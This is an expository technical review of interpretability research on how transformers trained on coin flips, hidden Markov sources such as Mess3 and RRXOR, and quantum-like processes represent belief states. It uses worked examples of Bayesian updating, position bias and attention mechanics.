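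The coin-flip activation from the previous section, a constant plus $n\,u + (\text{heads}-\text{tails})\,v$, shows why subtracting the position mean is useful. If the test data are balanced between heads and tails, the last term averages to zero at every position. Relative to the overall mean, the position mean is then $(n-\bar n)\,u$, where $\bar n$ is the average position. Subtracting it leaves variation only along $v$, so PCA recovers $v$ exactly, even when $u$ and $v$ are not at right angles and PCA on the original activations would mix them.

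The position mean depends on the test sequences. If every test coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, heads minus tails averages $0.4n$, and the position mean becomes $(n-\bar n)(u+0.4v)$. Subtracting this mean would also remove part of the count.

Song and Zhong applied the method to four pretrained language models and found that the position means follow a smooth curve, often a spiral. In GPT-2, whose activations have 768 entries, the curve mostly occupies 11 or 12 dimensions. They prove that the means form such a curve if the similarity between them changes smoothly with position, because a few slow waves along the sequence are then enough to approximate all the means. Plotting one slow wave against another produces a curve, so a single quantity such as position can take up several principal components.

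One of the models, BLOOM, still showed the curve when given random tokens. But the training data matter. In a small transformer that Song and Zhong trained on addition, the similarities jumped abruptly from one position to the next. The ten slowest waves accounted for about half of the pattern, compared with over 99 per cent in GPT-2. A network trained on coin flips might therefore have a smooth curve or a more irregular pattern.

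Position and context means were nearly at right angles in GPT-2, with an average cosine of about 0.04 to 0.05. The separation was less clear in Llama 2, where the average cosine ranged from 0.19 to 0.32 across datasets, above the roughly 0.1 that Song and Zhong give for random directions. Song and Zhong left out the first token, which distorts the plots, and the final layer, which usually has little position information. Both choices make sense for coin-flip networks too, because a start token can be an outlier that dominates the first component, and the final activation only has to encode the forecast.

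### Do early or late flips count for more?

An optimal predictor gives every flip of a coin equal weight. A single layer of even attention does this, but a second layer takes an average of averages. The first flip contributes to every average in the first layer, while the latest flip contributes only to its own. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculates the resulting weights for any number of layers. With two layers, flip $j$ out of $n$ has the weight

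$$w_j = \frac1n\left(\frac1j+\frac1{j+1}+\dots+\frac1n\right).$$

Residual connections add a direct path for the latest token. In the last column of this table, each layer is assumed to output an equal mix of its input and the attention average.

| Flip (of 10) | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with residual connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.293 | 0.123 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.085 | 0.071 |
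| 9 | 0.100 | 0.021 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.303 |

With the weights in the two-layer column, HHHHHHHTTT gives a "fraction of heads" of 0.935 and TTTHHHHHHH gives 0.371, although the true fraction is 0.7 in both cases. Unequal weights also make the fraction noisier. For a coin with a given bias, the weighted fraction of ten flips varies as much from sequence to sequence as a plain fraction of $1/\sum_j w_j^2\approx5.9$ flips. As sequences get longer, this equivalent number of flips approaches half the actual number.

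The last column has a U shape. Chowdhury found the same shape in a 24-layer language model with random weights, where the earliest and latest tokens influenced the output most. Removing the rotary encoding made almost no difference. The pretrained version of the model kept the broad U shape but also had peaks at boundaries between documents.

Wu and colleagues prove that with attention alone, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100 per cent as layers are added. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes residual connections and shows that later tokens keep some influence if the total weight of attention across all layers stays finite, however many layers there are. Encodings that favour nearby tokens also shift influence towards the end of the sequence. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured the strength of the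 residual connections in pretrained models and used it to predict each position's influence. Across 30 combinations of model and text, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory.

Experiments show that adding layers can strengthen or weaken a network's preference for early positions. Wu and colleagues compared retrieval accuracy for items at the first and last positions in small trained networks without position encodings. Increasing the depth from two layers to six widened the first position's advantage from 7.7 to 10.6 percentage points without residual connections, but narrowed it from 26.6 to 13.8 points with them. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured how important each input position was at each layer during next-word prediction.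 The preference for recent tokens grew steadily in deeper layers, while the slight preference for early tokens faded.

A network can learn the coin rule despite these built-in preferences. The two-layer transformer that Feder and Urbanke trained matched Laplace's rule almost perfectly, which it could not have done if it weighted the flips as unequally as the table suggests. Training can change the attention weights, and the residual stream can carry the first layer's even average past the second attention layer. Equal weighting is right only while the source stays the same. When the source moves between latent states, recent tokens carry more information about its current state than old ones, so a good predictor should favour them.

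## What shape do the activations take when the source has hidden states?

Counting tokens is enough to predict a coin's flips because the coin's bias stays the same throughout a sequence. A hidden Markov model moves between latent states, so a good predictor has to estimate which state the source is in now. The ideal summary of the past is the belief state, the probability of each latent state given the tokens so far.

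### Updating a belief state

An HMM has one matrix for each token. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $T^{(v)}$ is the probability that a source in latent state $i$ moves to state $j$ and emits token $v$. If the row vector $\eta$ holds the current beliefs, the beliefs after token $v$ are

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(v)}}{\eta\,T^{(v)}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The numerator gives the probability of each new state together with the token $v$. The denominator is the total probability of that token, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule, applied once per token.

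Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, defined Mess3 with two adjustable numbers: $x$, the probability of moving to each of the other two latent states, and $\alpha$, the probability of then emitting the new state's own token. The other two tokens share the remaining probability equally. Call the latent states A, B and C, and their own tokens 0, 1 and 2. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $x=0.15$, the matrices for the first two tokens are

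$$T^{(0)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.42&0.03&0.03\\0.09&0.14&0.03\\0.09&0.03&0.14\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.14&0.09&0.03\\0.03&0.42&0.03\\0.03&0.09&0.14\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entry 0.42, for example, is the probability of staying in A (0.7) multiplied by the probability of then emitting 0 (0.6).

Before any tokens, the beliefs are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), because the source spends equal time in each state. If the first token is 0, multiplying the beliefs by $T^{(0)}$ gives (0.200, 0.067, 0.067), and dividing by their sum, 1/3, gives the new beliefs (0.600, 0.200, 0.200). If the next token is 1, multiplying these by $T^{(1)}$ gives (0.096, 0.156, 0.052), and dividing by their sum, 0.304, gives (0.316, 0.513, 0.171).

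| Tokens so far | Belief in A, B, C | Forecast for 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| 0 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.392, 0.304, 0.304 |
| 00 | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 | 0.422, 0.289, 0.289 |
| 01 | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 | 0.329, 0.373, 0.298 |
| 10 | 0.513, 0.316, 0.171 | 0.373, 0.329, 0.298 |

The sequences 01 and 10 contain the same tokens but lead to different beliefs, so counts are no longer a sufficient statistic. The observer also never becomes certain of the hidden state. Even after an arbitrarily long run of 0s, the probability it assigns to state A stays below 9/11 (about 0.818), because the source may have just moved and emitted a stray 0.

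### Why the belief states form a fractal

Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one hidden state, and the centre represents equal belief in all three. The general shape is called a simplex, which is a line segment for two states and a solid tetrahedron for four.

Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020), in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, treat each token as a function that moves every point in the simplex to a new one. In the worked example, token 0 moves the three corners to (0.875, 0.063, 0.063), (0.346, 0.538, 0.115) and (0.346, 0.115, 0.538). This shrinks the whole triangle to 22 per cent of its original area and places it near corner A. Tokens 1 and 2 do the same near the other two corners. The three small triangles overlap a little and together cover at most 67 per cent of the original, so at least a third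 of it cannot be reached after one token. After a second token, each small triangle contains a shrunken copy of this pattern, including its gaps. Further tokens repeat this at ever smaller scales, although the overlaps can fill some of the gaps.

The last token therefore determines which small triangle the belief is in, the token before it determines which smaller triangle inside that one, and so on, so older tokens affect only the fine detail. Jurgens and Crutchfield measure the distance between two beliefs by comparing the odds they give to each pair of states, on a logarithmic scale. Each token in the worked example reduces this distance to at most 11/17 of its previous value, according to a formula they quote. If two observers start with different beliefs and see the same ten tokens, at most 1.3 per cent of the distance between their beliefs remains.

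The forum post *Why would belief states have a fractal structure* compares this to the "chaos game", a method of drawing fractals. One starts with any point, applies one of several shrinking functions chosen at random, marks the result and repeats from there. With three functions that each halve the distance to a different corner of a triangle, the marks form the Sierpinski triangle, a fractal made of three half-size copies of itself. In Mess3, each token determines which function to apply.

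Marzen and Crutchfield estimated how completely the belief states fill the triangle by dividing it into small boxes and counting how many contained at least one belief state. Halving the width of the boxes doubles this count for a line, which has dimension 1, and quadruples it for a solid area, which has dimension 2. For the settings in the worked example, they found a dimension of about 1.8, so halving the width multiplies the count by about 3.5.

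Some sources have simpler belief states. In the earlier example of a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, an observer soon works out the source's exact position and then cycles through three beliefs. In that source, the latent state and the next token determine the next latent state. Mess3 lacks this property, and Jurgens and Crutchfield explain that optimal prediction of sources like Mess3 generally requires infinitely many belief states, even though the source has only a few latent states.

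### Finding the fractal in a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 with $\alpha=0.85$ and $x=0.05$, giving it only the tokens, not the source's hidden states. They then fitted a linear probe from its 64-number activations just before the readout to the three probabilities in the belief state, using every possible input at every position. When they plotted the probe's outputs in the triangle, the points formed the predicted fractal. The mean squared error was 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02.

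A probe from 64 numbers to three has only 195 adjustable weights and constants, far too few to place each of the 88,572 possible sequences of one to ten tokens individually. The two checks described earlier, fitting on 20 per cent of the inputs and shuffling the belief states, support this. Shai and colleagues repeated each one 1,000 times. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) also recommends the shuffling test when a probe does well on new inputs, to rule out a linear map flexible enough to fit any target.

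Another possible explanation is that the probe itself computes the belief state, since the tokens determine that state and almost any rich encoding of them might contain enough information. To test this, Shai and colleagues fitted new probes at several points during training. The early network had the same architecture and received the same tokens, but its probe produced only a blurred shape. The fractal sharpened gradually as the prediction loss fell, so the good fit at the end depends on what the network has learned. Piotrowski and colleagues also found a closely matching shape in the final activations of their Mess3 networks with PCA, which uses no belief labels.

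*Why would belief states have a fractal structure* points out that any system that tracks the latent state by Bayesian updating will have beliefs that form this fractal. A linear copy of it in the activations means that the network represents the probabilities of the latent states linearly, and the fractal shape follows from that. The fractal is mainly useful as a demanding test, because a rough approximation to the beliefs would blur its fine detail.

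Mess3 has a weakness as a test, however. *Towards understanding the representation of belief state*, another forum post, shows that its next-token forecasts determine the belief state completely, except in special cases such as $\alpha=1/3$, where the tokens reveal nothing about the state. In the worked example, the forecast for each token is

$$0.26 + 0.22\times(\text{belief in that token's own state}).$$

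Anyone who knows the three forecasts can therefore calculate the beliefs. A network that predicts the next token perfectly must have information about the beliefs in its final activation, whether or not it represents the latent states for any other purpose. This does not fully explain why a linear probe works so well, because the readout turns the activation into logarithms of the forecasts, and taking logarithms bends the triangle.

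### A source whose forecasts hide the belief state

Shai and colleagues used a second source to separate beliefs from forecasts. Random-Random-XOR, or RRXOR, repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, as in 011 110 000 101 (spaces added). Any two tokens are uncorrelated, so an observer has to look at longer patterns to find where each group of three begins.

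The source has five hidden states and 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. For example, an observer who knows that a new group is about to begin gives each token a probability of one half, and so does an observer who knows that the first bit of a group was 1. The two beliefs are different because they imply different things about later tokens.

No single layer of the trained network represented the RRXOR belief states well, but the expected arrangement appeared when Shai and colleagues joined the activations from all the layers into one vector and fitted a probe to it. They compared the distances between pairs of belief states in the network's representation with the distances between the true belief states and with the distances between the next-token forecasts. The true belief states gave an $R^2$, the share of the variation that a straight-line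 fit explains, of 0.95, while the next-token forecasts gave only 0.31. For Mess3 both comparisons gave a close match, as expected for a source whose next-token forecasts determine the belief states.

A chance fit is a greater concern for RRXOR than for Mess3, because the probe takes at least 256 inputs (four layers of width 64, joined) and the source can generate at most about 1,300 different sequences of up to ten tokens. But the probe's error fell along with the prediction loss during training, as it did for Mess3. The error would not fall this way if the fit depended only on the probe's number of weights.

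### Why predicting one token preserves information about later ones

The training loss at each position depends only on the forecast for the next token. The simpler source, which repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, shows why a network might still keep information that isn't needed for this forecast. After 01, the next token must be the random bit. After 10, it is equally likely that the 1 was the random bit and the next token is 1, or that the 0 was the random bit and the next token is 0. In both cases, the best forecast gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each.

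Now suppose the next token is 0. After 010 the following token must be 0, and after 100 it must be 1. A predictor that had treated 01 and 10 as the same could not tell these cases apart. Its average loss would be one bit at a position where the optimal loss is zero.

As with coin flips, this argument is conclusive only for a recurrent network, because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem implying that an optimal recurrent predictor's memory must contain everything from the past that helps predict the whole future. They hypothesize that an optimal transformer must also hold this information at each position, somewhere among its layers.

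This is plausible because attention lets later positions use the intermediate activations of earlier ones, so training adjusts those activations to reduce the loss at later positions as well. The activation after the last layer feeds only the next-token readout, so the network can drop distinctions between belief states there if they don't affect that prediction. This is consistent with the poor fit for RRXOR in the final layer and the good fit for Mess3.

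The theory does not require the representation to be linear. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer for RRXOR with hand-chosen weights that predicts perfectly but does not arrange its belief states linearly. The linear arrangement is an experimental finding about the solutions that training reaches. In their original forum post, Shai and colleagues also note that they tested for the belief states but not whether the network updates them by Bayes' rule.

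### What happens with longer training

If training rewards accurate beliefs, longer training should bring the activations closer to the ideal. Farrugia-Roberts tested this with the 16 Mess3 networks described earlier, which trained for 10 million steps, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues' network. Farrugia-Roberts measured the excess prediction loss and the error of a newly fitted probe at regular intervals.

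Both errors fell together, roughly as power laws. In an exact power law, every tenfold increase in training divides the error by the same factor. The real curves had several stretches with different slopes, and Farrugia-Roberts describes the improvement only as smooth and roughly a power law. The experiment does not show that better representations caused the better predictions, since both could result from the same changes to the weights.

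Farrugia-Roberts continued one run to 100 million steps. The probe error reached a minimum, rose again and then seemed to level off, which would not happen if the network were steadily approaching the ideal belief states. The proposed explanation is that a transformer of finite size cannot represent the ideal beliefs exactly, so training leads it towards a nearby arrangement it can represent.

A one-dimensional example shows how this could produce the upturn. Put the ideal at 0 and the arrangement that the network can reach at −0.1. Suppose that the network approaches −0.1 from above, and that its distance from that point shrinks from 1 to 0.3, 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01:

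| Distance from the reachable point | Network's position | Squared error from the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.8100 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.0000 |
| 0.03 | −0.07 | 0.0049 |
| 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.0081 |

The network moves steadily toward its end point, but on the way it passes closer to the ideal than that end point is. Its error from the ideal therefore falls at first, then rises and settles at 0.01.

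Farrugia-Roberts devised this explanation after seeing the error start to rise at around 50 million steps, then used it to correctly predict that the error would level off. A simple version of the model did not fit the measured curve in detail, and the rise was seen in only a single run. Even so, the result suggests that the exact belief state is a very good approximation to what the network represents, but perhaps not what the representation eventually converges to.

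### Sources that need infinitely many latent states

Some sources have a short mathematical description but require an HMM with infinitely many latent states. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on several such sources to find out what replaces the belief state.

An ordinary HMM is in exactly one latent state at a time, and a belief is a probability distribution over those states. With three states, the beliefs lie in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. A generalised HMM uses the same update formula but allows negative numbers in its matrices and state vector, as long as every sequence of tokens has a valid probability. The vector still determines the probabilities of future tokens, but its entries are no longer the probabilities of latent states. These vectors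 can lie in a shape with curved edges, such as a disc, which has infinitely many extreme points.

One of the sources, the Bloch Walk, emits four tokens. A single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, can generate its sequences, but no HMM with finitely many hidden states can. The part of the qubit's state that matters for prediction is a point $(u,v)$ in a disc of radius 1. With the settings that Riechers and colleagues used, the predicted probabilities are $0.25\pm0.0687v$ for tokens 0 and 1, and $0.25\pm0.0687u$ for tokens 2 and 3.

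| Tokens so far | Point $(u,v)$ | Forecast for 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0.250, 0.250, 0.250, 0.250 |
| 0 | (0, 0.275) | 0.269, 0.231, 0.250, 0.250 |
| 02 | (0.275, −0.264) | 0.232, 0.268, 0.269, 0.231 |

After a 0, another 0 is more likely than a 1, but if a 2 comes next, a 1 becomes more likely than a 0. Two numbers are enough to summarize all such effects, however long the sequence becomes.

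Another source, the Moon process, needs infinitely many latent states, and no quantum system of finite size can produce it. A three-dimensional generalised HMM can, and Riechers and colleagues call such sources "post-quantum". The points for the Moon process form curved bands that look like a crescent moon.

Riechers and colleagues trained ordinary four-layer transformers and three types of recurrent network, all of width 64, to predict the next token. A linear probe on the concatenated activations of all layers recovered the disc for the Bloch Walk and the crescent for the Moon process. For the transformer and the LSTM, they also compared the angles between pairs of points with the theoretical angles and found an $R^2$ between 0.99 and 1.00.

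The terms "quantum" and "post-quantum" describe the mathematics of the source. The networks run on ordinary computers, and their activations are numbers that can vary continuously, which is enough to represent a point in a disc. The networks could not replace a large quantum computer, because a source that needs $N$ qubits can require up to $2^{2N}$ dimensions, or about a million for ten qubits.

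Riechers and colleagues also tried to fit a conventional alternative, a model whose state is just the last three tokens. For the Bloch Walk it has $4^3=64$ states, equal to the network's width. It fit much worse, with an $R^2$ of 0.56 or less for the quantum and post-quantum sources. This rules out a simple record of the last three tokens. It is weaker evidence against other finite approximations, because any two states of this model are either identical or completely distinct, while the true points vary smoothly.

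Different networks can arrive at the same shape because it reflects the probability of each possible future given the history. These probabilities are the same for all the HMMs that can generate the same sequences, none of which the network is shown. If the probabilities after one history are the average of those after two others, its point lies halfway between theirs. The smallest representation that preserves all such relationships is unique apart from linear changes such as stretching and rotation, which a linear probe can undo.

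The Bloch Walk has the same limitation as Mess3. Its four forecasts determine $u$ and $v$ exactly, so a network that predicts well must have the position in the disc available at its output. A fourth source, FRDN, is a stronger test because it has only two tokens, so each forecast is a single number, while the full summary of the past needs three. The probe recovered this summary too in all four types of network, and did much worse on untrained networks with the same number of activations.

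## How do attention and the feed-forward layer compute these beliefs?

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, so the belief after ten tokens depends on the belief after nine, and so on back to the start. A transformer's attention layer instead handles all positions at once, and the first layer computes each token's contribution without reference to the other tokens. Adding layers allows more steps, but a four-layer network has only four rounds of attention, however long the sequence.

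Piotrowski and colleagues worked out how close a single attention layer could come to Bayesian updating under this restriction, then compared the result with one-layer networks trained on Mess3.

### Adding up independent corrections

Their formula starts from the belief an observer would hold before any tokens. For each token, it works out how much that token alone would change the belief about the current latent state, and it adds up all these changes:

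$$r_d = P(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\bigl[P(S_d\mid z_s)-P(S_d)\bigr].$$

Here $S_d$ is the latent state at position $d$ and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. Piotrowski and colleagues call this constrained belief updating. Each correction in square brackets depends only on one token and its distance, so a single attention layer can compute it. The formula ignores interactions between tokens. In exact updating, for example, a second 0 raises the belief in state A by less than the first did, because A is already likely.

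Corrections fade with distance because the source changes latent state. In Mess3, it moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ at each step. For $x$ up to 1/3, this is the same as picking a new state at random from all three with probability $3x$ and otherwise staying in the current one. A random pick erases what a token revealed about the old state, so each step multiplies the correction by $1-3x$. This factor is an eigenvalue of the source's transition matrix, meaning that the matrix scales certain vectors by it.

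With the settings of the earlier worked example, $\alpha=0.6$ and $x=0.15$, the factor is 0.55. A single 0 changes the beliefs from (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) to (0.600, 0.200, 0.200), a correction of (0.267, −0.133, −0.133). A single 1 gives a correction of (−0.133, 0.267, −0.133). In the sequence 01, the 0 is one step old, so its correction has shrunk to 55 per cent:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.333\\0.333\\0.333\end{pmatrix}+0.55\begin{pmatrix}0.267\\-0.133\\-0.133\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-0.133\\0.267\\-0.133\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.347\\0.527\\0.127\end{pmatrix}.$$

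The exact belief is (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). Using the constrained belief instead would have little effect on the next forecast. It would lower the probability of token 2 from 0.298 to 0.288 and raise the average loss by about 0.0004 bits.

(The paper's appendix also gives a version of the formula that rescales each row of a token's matrix to sum to 1. That version ignores what the token reveals about the previous latent state. For these settings its corrections point in the same directions but are only 71 per cent as long.)

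### Predicting the network's weights

If an attention head implements the constrained update, the attention weight times the value vector must equal the faded correction for each earlier token. Write $\zeta$ for the factor $1-3x$, $c(z)$ for the correction from token $z$ before any fading, and $f$ for a linear map from the residual stream to the plane of the belief triangle. Piotrowski and colleagues derive three conditions:

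$$A_{d+1,s}=\zeta A_{d,s}\quad(d>s),$$

$$f(v_s)=\frac{\zeta}{A_{s+1,s}}\,c(z_s),\qquad f(e_s)=\Bigl(1-\frac{\zeta A_{s,s}}{A_{s+1,s}}\Bigr)c(z_s).$$

The first condition makes the attention to a token shrink by the same factor for each position further away it is. The second makes all value vectors for the same token point in the same direction, which is towards that token's corner of the triangle when $\alpha$ is above 1/3. The third concerns the embedding $e_s$, which supplies any part of the current token's correction that the attention head doesn't supply.

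The attention weights also have to sum to one, which a pure geometric decay would not do for a short sequence. One solution is to give the first token all the weight that is left over. For a factor of 0.55, the weights at position 4 are then:

| Token | Attention weight |
|---|---|
| Fourth (current) | 0.450 |
| Third | 0.248 |
| Second | 0.136 |
| First | 0.166 |

The first token has 2.22 times the weight that its distance alone would give it, so its value vector must be shorter to compensate. In this solution, the embeddings contribute nothing, the first token's value vector is as long as its correction, and each later value vector is 2.22 times as long as its correction. For the sequence 01, the head places a weight of 0.55 on the 0 and 0.45 on the 1. Its output is $0.55\,c(0)+0.45\times2.22\,c(1)$, or $0.55\,c(0)+c(1)$, which matches the formula.

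Trained networks looked much like this. Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate one-layer network for each setting of Mess3, on about 15 million tokens. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $x=0.15$, the value vectors formed three clusters at the corners of a triangle, and the embeddings lay close to its centre. Attention depended almost entirely on the distance between tokens and decayed at close to the predicted rate. The second position attended to the first token much more strongly than later positions attended to the token just before them, and the first token's value vector was correspondingly short.

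One prediction failed because the embeddings at the first two positions lay along the predicted lines but pointed the opposite way. Piotrowski and colleagues could not explain the reversal.

The predicted lengths of the value vectors and embeddings depend on some of the learned attention weights, so the equations do not determine every weight in advance. The close match is still strong evidence, because the source alone determines the fading rate and the conditions link three sets of numbers that training could have set in many other ways.

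### Two fractals and the warping between them

PCA shows one fractal in the activations just after attention and a different one after the feed-forward network. The constrained update explains the first. When a new token arrives, all the existing corrections shrink by the same factor and the new token's correction is added. Each token shrinks the whole pattern towards the centre to 55 per cent of its width, then shifts it in one of three directions. The same rule produces the Sierpinski triangle when the pattern shrinks to 50 per cent. At 55 per cent, the three shifted copies are slightly too large to fit side by side, so they overlap.

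Exact updating also produces three smaller copies, but it distorts them, because dividing by the probability of the token shrinks some parts of the triangle more than others. The feed-forward network has to add this distortion. For these sequences, the belief in state A shows how much it has to change:

| Tokens so far | Sum of corrections | Exact belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
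| 01 | 0.347 | 0.316 |
| 00 | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| 000 | 0.827 | 0.788 |
| a very long run of 0s | 0.926 | 0.818 |

The sum needs no correction after a single token, but after a long run it greatly overstates certainty, and the feed-forward network has to move the point back from the corner. The network processes each position separately, so it can make this correction only to the extent that sequences with the same activation after attention also have the same exact belief.

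Piotrowski and colleagues describe the learned mapping as a smooth warping that stretches some regions and compresses others while keeping distinct regions apart. They did not derive a formula for it, so their account of the feed-forward network is much less complete than their account of attention. They also report that later layers in deeper networks refine the representation further.

The PCA results contain more than these two fractals. Two components are enough to describe a flat triangle, but for $\alpha=0.6$ and $x=0.15$ the first two explain only 89 per cent of the variance after attention and 77 per cent after the feed-forward network. A third component brings both figures to 98 or 99 per cent. For $\alpha=0.2$, a single component explains 96 per cent of the final variance. Mess3 is symmetric in its three tokens, so the belief states vary equally in every direction in the triangle's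 plane. This component therefore probably reflects something other than beliefs, perhaps position.

### Why some sources need a second head

If $x$ is above 1/3, the source is more likely to move to a given other state than to stay where it is, and the factor $1-3x$ is negative. At the extreme, $x=0.5$, the source never stays in the same latent state for two steps and the factor is −0.5. With $\alpha=0.6$, a single 0 then has this effect on the belief in state A, if the observer sees no other tokens:

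| Steps since the 0 | Belief in A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.300 |

The 0 makes A the most likely state now. Because the source always moves to a different state, A is less likely than average one step later and more likely than average the step after that. The correction alternates between positive and negative as it fades.

A single attention head cannot reproduce this. Attention weights are never negative, so a token's value vector pushes every later position in the same direction. Here the same 0 would have to push one position away from A and the next towards A. The embedding can handle the current token separately, but this does not help with the alternation among earlier tokens.

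Two heads can produce corrections of alternating sign if their value vectors point in opposite directions. In the simplest solution that Piotrowski and colleagues derive, one head attends to tokens an even number of steps back and adds their corrections, while the other attends to tokens an odd number of steps back and subtracts theirs. The two-head networks they trained had opposing value vectors, and the heads' combined effect followed the predicted alternating pattern.

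With one head and $x=0.5$, the network learned the belief geometry incompletely, and its forecasts were worse. Adding a second head brought the geometry close to the exact one. One layer with two heads was enough for good forecasts at every setting tested. The activations also took up more dimensions at $x=0.5$, where three components explained 89 to 92 per cent of the variance after attention, compared with 97 to 99 per cent at $x=0.15$.

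The same reasoning applies to other sources. Mess3 has a single fading factor, but a source with more latent states can have several eigenvalues. The constrained update is then a sum of corrections that fade at different rates, and several heads could each compute part of it. Piotrowski and colleagues caution that their equations no longer correspond exactly to individual weights when the first layer has many heads.

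### Where adding corrections fails

For Mess3, the constrained update closely matched the activations after attention when $\alpha$ was between 0.2 and 0.6. Outside this range the mismatch grew gradually, but the overall shape stayed similar.

A likely reason is that a sum of corrections may not be a valid set of probabilities. For $x=0.15$, every possible sum stays inside the belief triangle only if $\alpha$ is between about 0.183 and 0.633, very close to the range where the formula worked well. With the more informative tokens that Shai and colleagues used ($\alpha=0.85$, $x=0.05$), the formula would give state A a "probability" of 3.10 after ten 0s in a row. A feed-forward network could in principle bring such points back into the triangle, but an attention layer that follows the formula would leave it much more to correct. Piotrowski and colleagues did not test this explanation.

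RRXOR, the source that emits two random bits and then their XOR, presents a more basic problem. Its five latent states have these probabilities before and after an observer sees a single 0:

| Latent state | Before | After a 0 | One unseen token later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new group is about to start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| First bit was 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| First bit was 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Third bit will be 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
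| Third bit will be 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The 0 rules out that the source has just emitted a 1 as the first bit of a group. After one more token, whose value the observer does not know, this information does not help predict the third bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was. The correction therefore falls to zero after one step, so under the constrained update there is nothing for attention to collect from earlier tokens. A predictor that followed the formula would always assign each token a probability of one half and have a loss of 1 bit per token. An observer who knows where each group begins has an average loss of 2/3 of a bit per token.

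Trained networks do better than the formula, and Shai and colleagues recovered the RRXOR belief states from the activations of all layers together. The useful information lies in combinations of tokens, which a sum of separate corrections leaves out. An early attention layer could bring the two previous tokens to each position, where the feed-forward network could check whether the three bits fit the XOR rule. A later attention layer could then collect these results to find where the groups begin.

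It is not yet clear whether networks work this way. In exploratory experiments with a four-layer transformer trained on RRXOR, most heads in the last layer gave exponentially less weight to more distant tokens, and the value vectors formed two loose clusters, one for each token. This partly resembles the Mess3 networks, where the decay appeared in the first and only attention layer. But no formula predicts the pattern or its rate of decay for RRXOR. The network's loss was also still about 12 per cent above the optimum, so the similarities may depend on incomplete training.

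### Bayesian wind tunnels

Agarwal and colleagues studied larger transformers, with about 2.7 million parameters, on tasks where the rules change with every sequence. A network therefore cannot store the details of one source in its weights the way it can for Mess3.

In the pairing task, each sequence reveals its 20 pairs one at a time. After $k$ pairs, the remaining $20-k$ outputs are equally likely for a new input, so the entropy of the ideal forecast is $\log_2(20-k)$. It starts at 4.32 bits and falls to 1 bit when two outputs remain. In the HMM task, each sequence comes from a new HMM with five latent states and five tokens. A header encodes the HMM's transition and emission probabilities, so the network has to apply these rules but not infer them.

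To measure accuracy, Agarwal and colleagues took the difference between the entropy of the network's forecast and that of the ideal one, and averaged its size over all positions:

| Task | Transformer | Plain feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 0.003 to 0.007 bits | 1.85 bits |
| HMM | 0.000075 bits; 0.049 bits in a comparison of architectures | 0.40 bits |

The two HMM results for transformers differ by a factor of about 650, so the smaller one is not a reliable guide to what the architecture usually achieves. Two different forecasts can also have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues measured the divergence between the complete forecasts in the pairing task. It was about 0.0012 bits for new inputs.

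The comparison with the feed-forward network is weaker evidence than it looks for their conclusion that attention is necessary for this kind of inference. In the pairing task, a predictor that ignored the earlier pairs and gave every output a probability of 1/20 would have an average entropy error of only about 1.1 bits. The feed-forward network did worse than that, so it must have had some problem besides lacking access to earlier tokens.

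Their own tests of other architectures also suggest that attention is not generally necessary. Mamba, a recurrent architecture that adjusts its memory update to each input, had an error of 0.024 to 0.027 bits on the HMM task, about half the transformer's 0.049. Attention had a clearer advantage when the network had to look up one of 16 stored pairs. The transformer reached 100 per cent accuracy after 12 passes through the training data, while Mamba reached 97.8 per cent after 30. An LSTM got 0.5 per cent right, which is about chance.

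The LSTM also failed on the HMM task, although LSTMs can represent belief states for the fixed sources in the previous section. Training can build a fixed source's update rule into the weights, but in the HMM task the network has to read the rule from the header and apply it to every token.

### What each component does

Agarwal and colleagues propose that attention selects and moves the relevant information while the feed-forward layers do most of the numerical updating. In the pairing task, the first layer's keys for different tokens were nearly at right angles, which lets a later position pick out one token without interference from the rest. Disabling one first-layer head in particular severely damaged the forecasts. In deeper layers, attention concentrated on the options that earlier pairs had not ruled out.

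One test of where the calculations take place used a linear probe, fitted just before each component to read the entropy of the ideal belief and then applied unchanged just after it. The probe's error fell most across the feed-forward layers. This supports the proposed division of labour, but many different beliefs have the same entropy, so the test does not show where the network computes the beliefs themselves.

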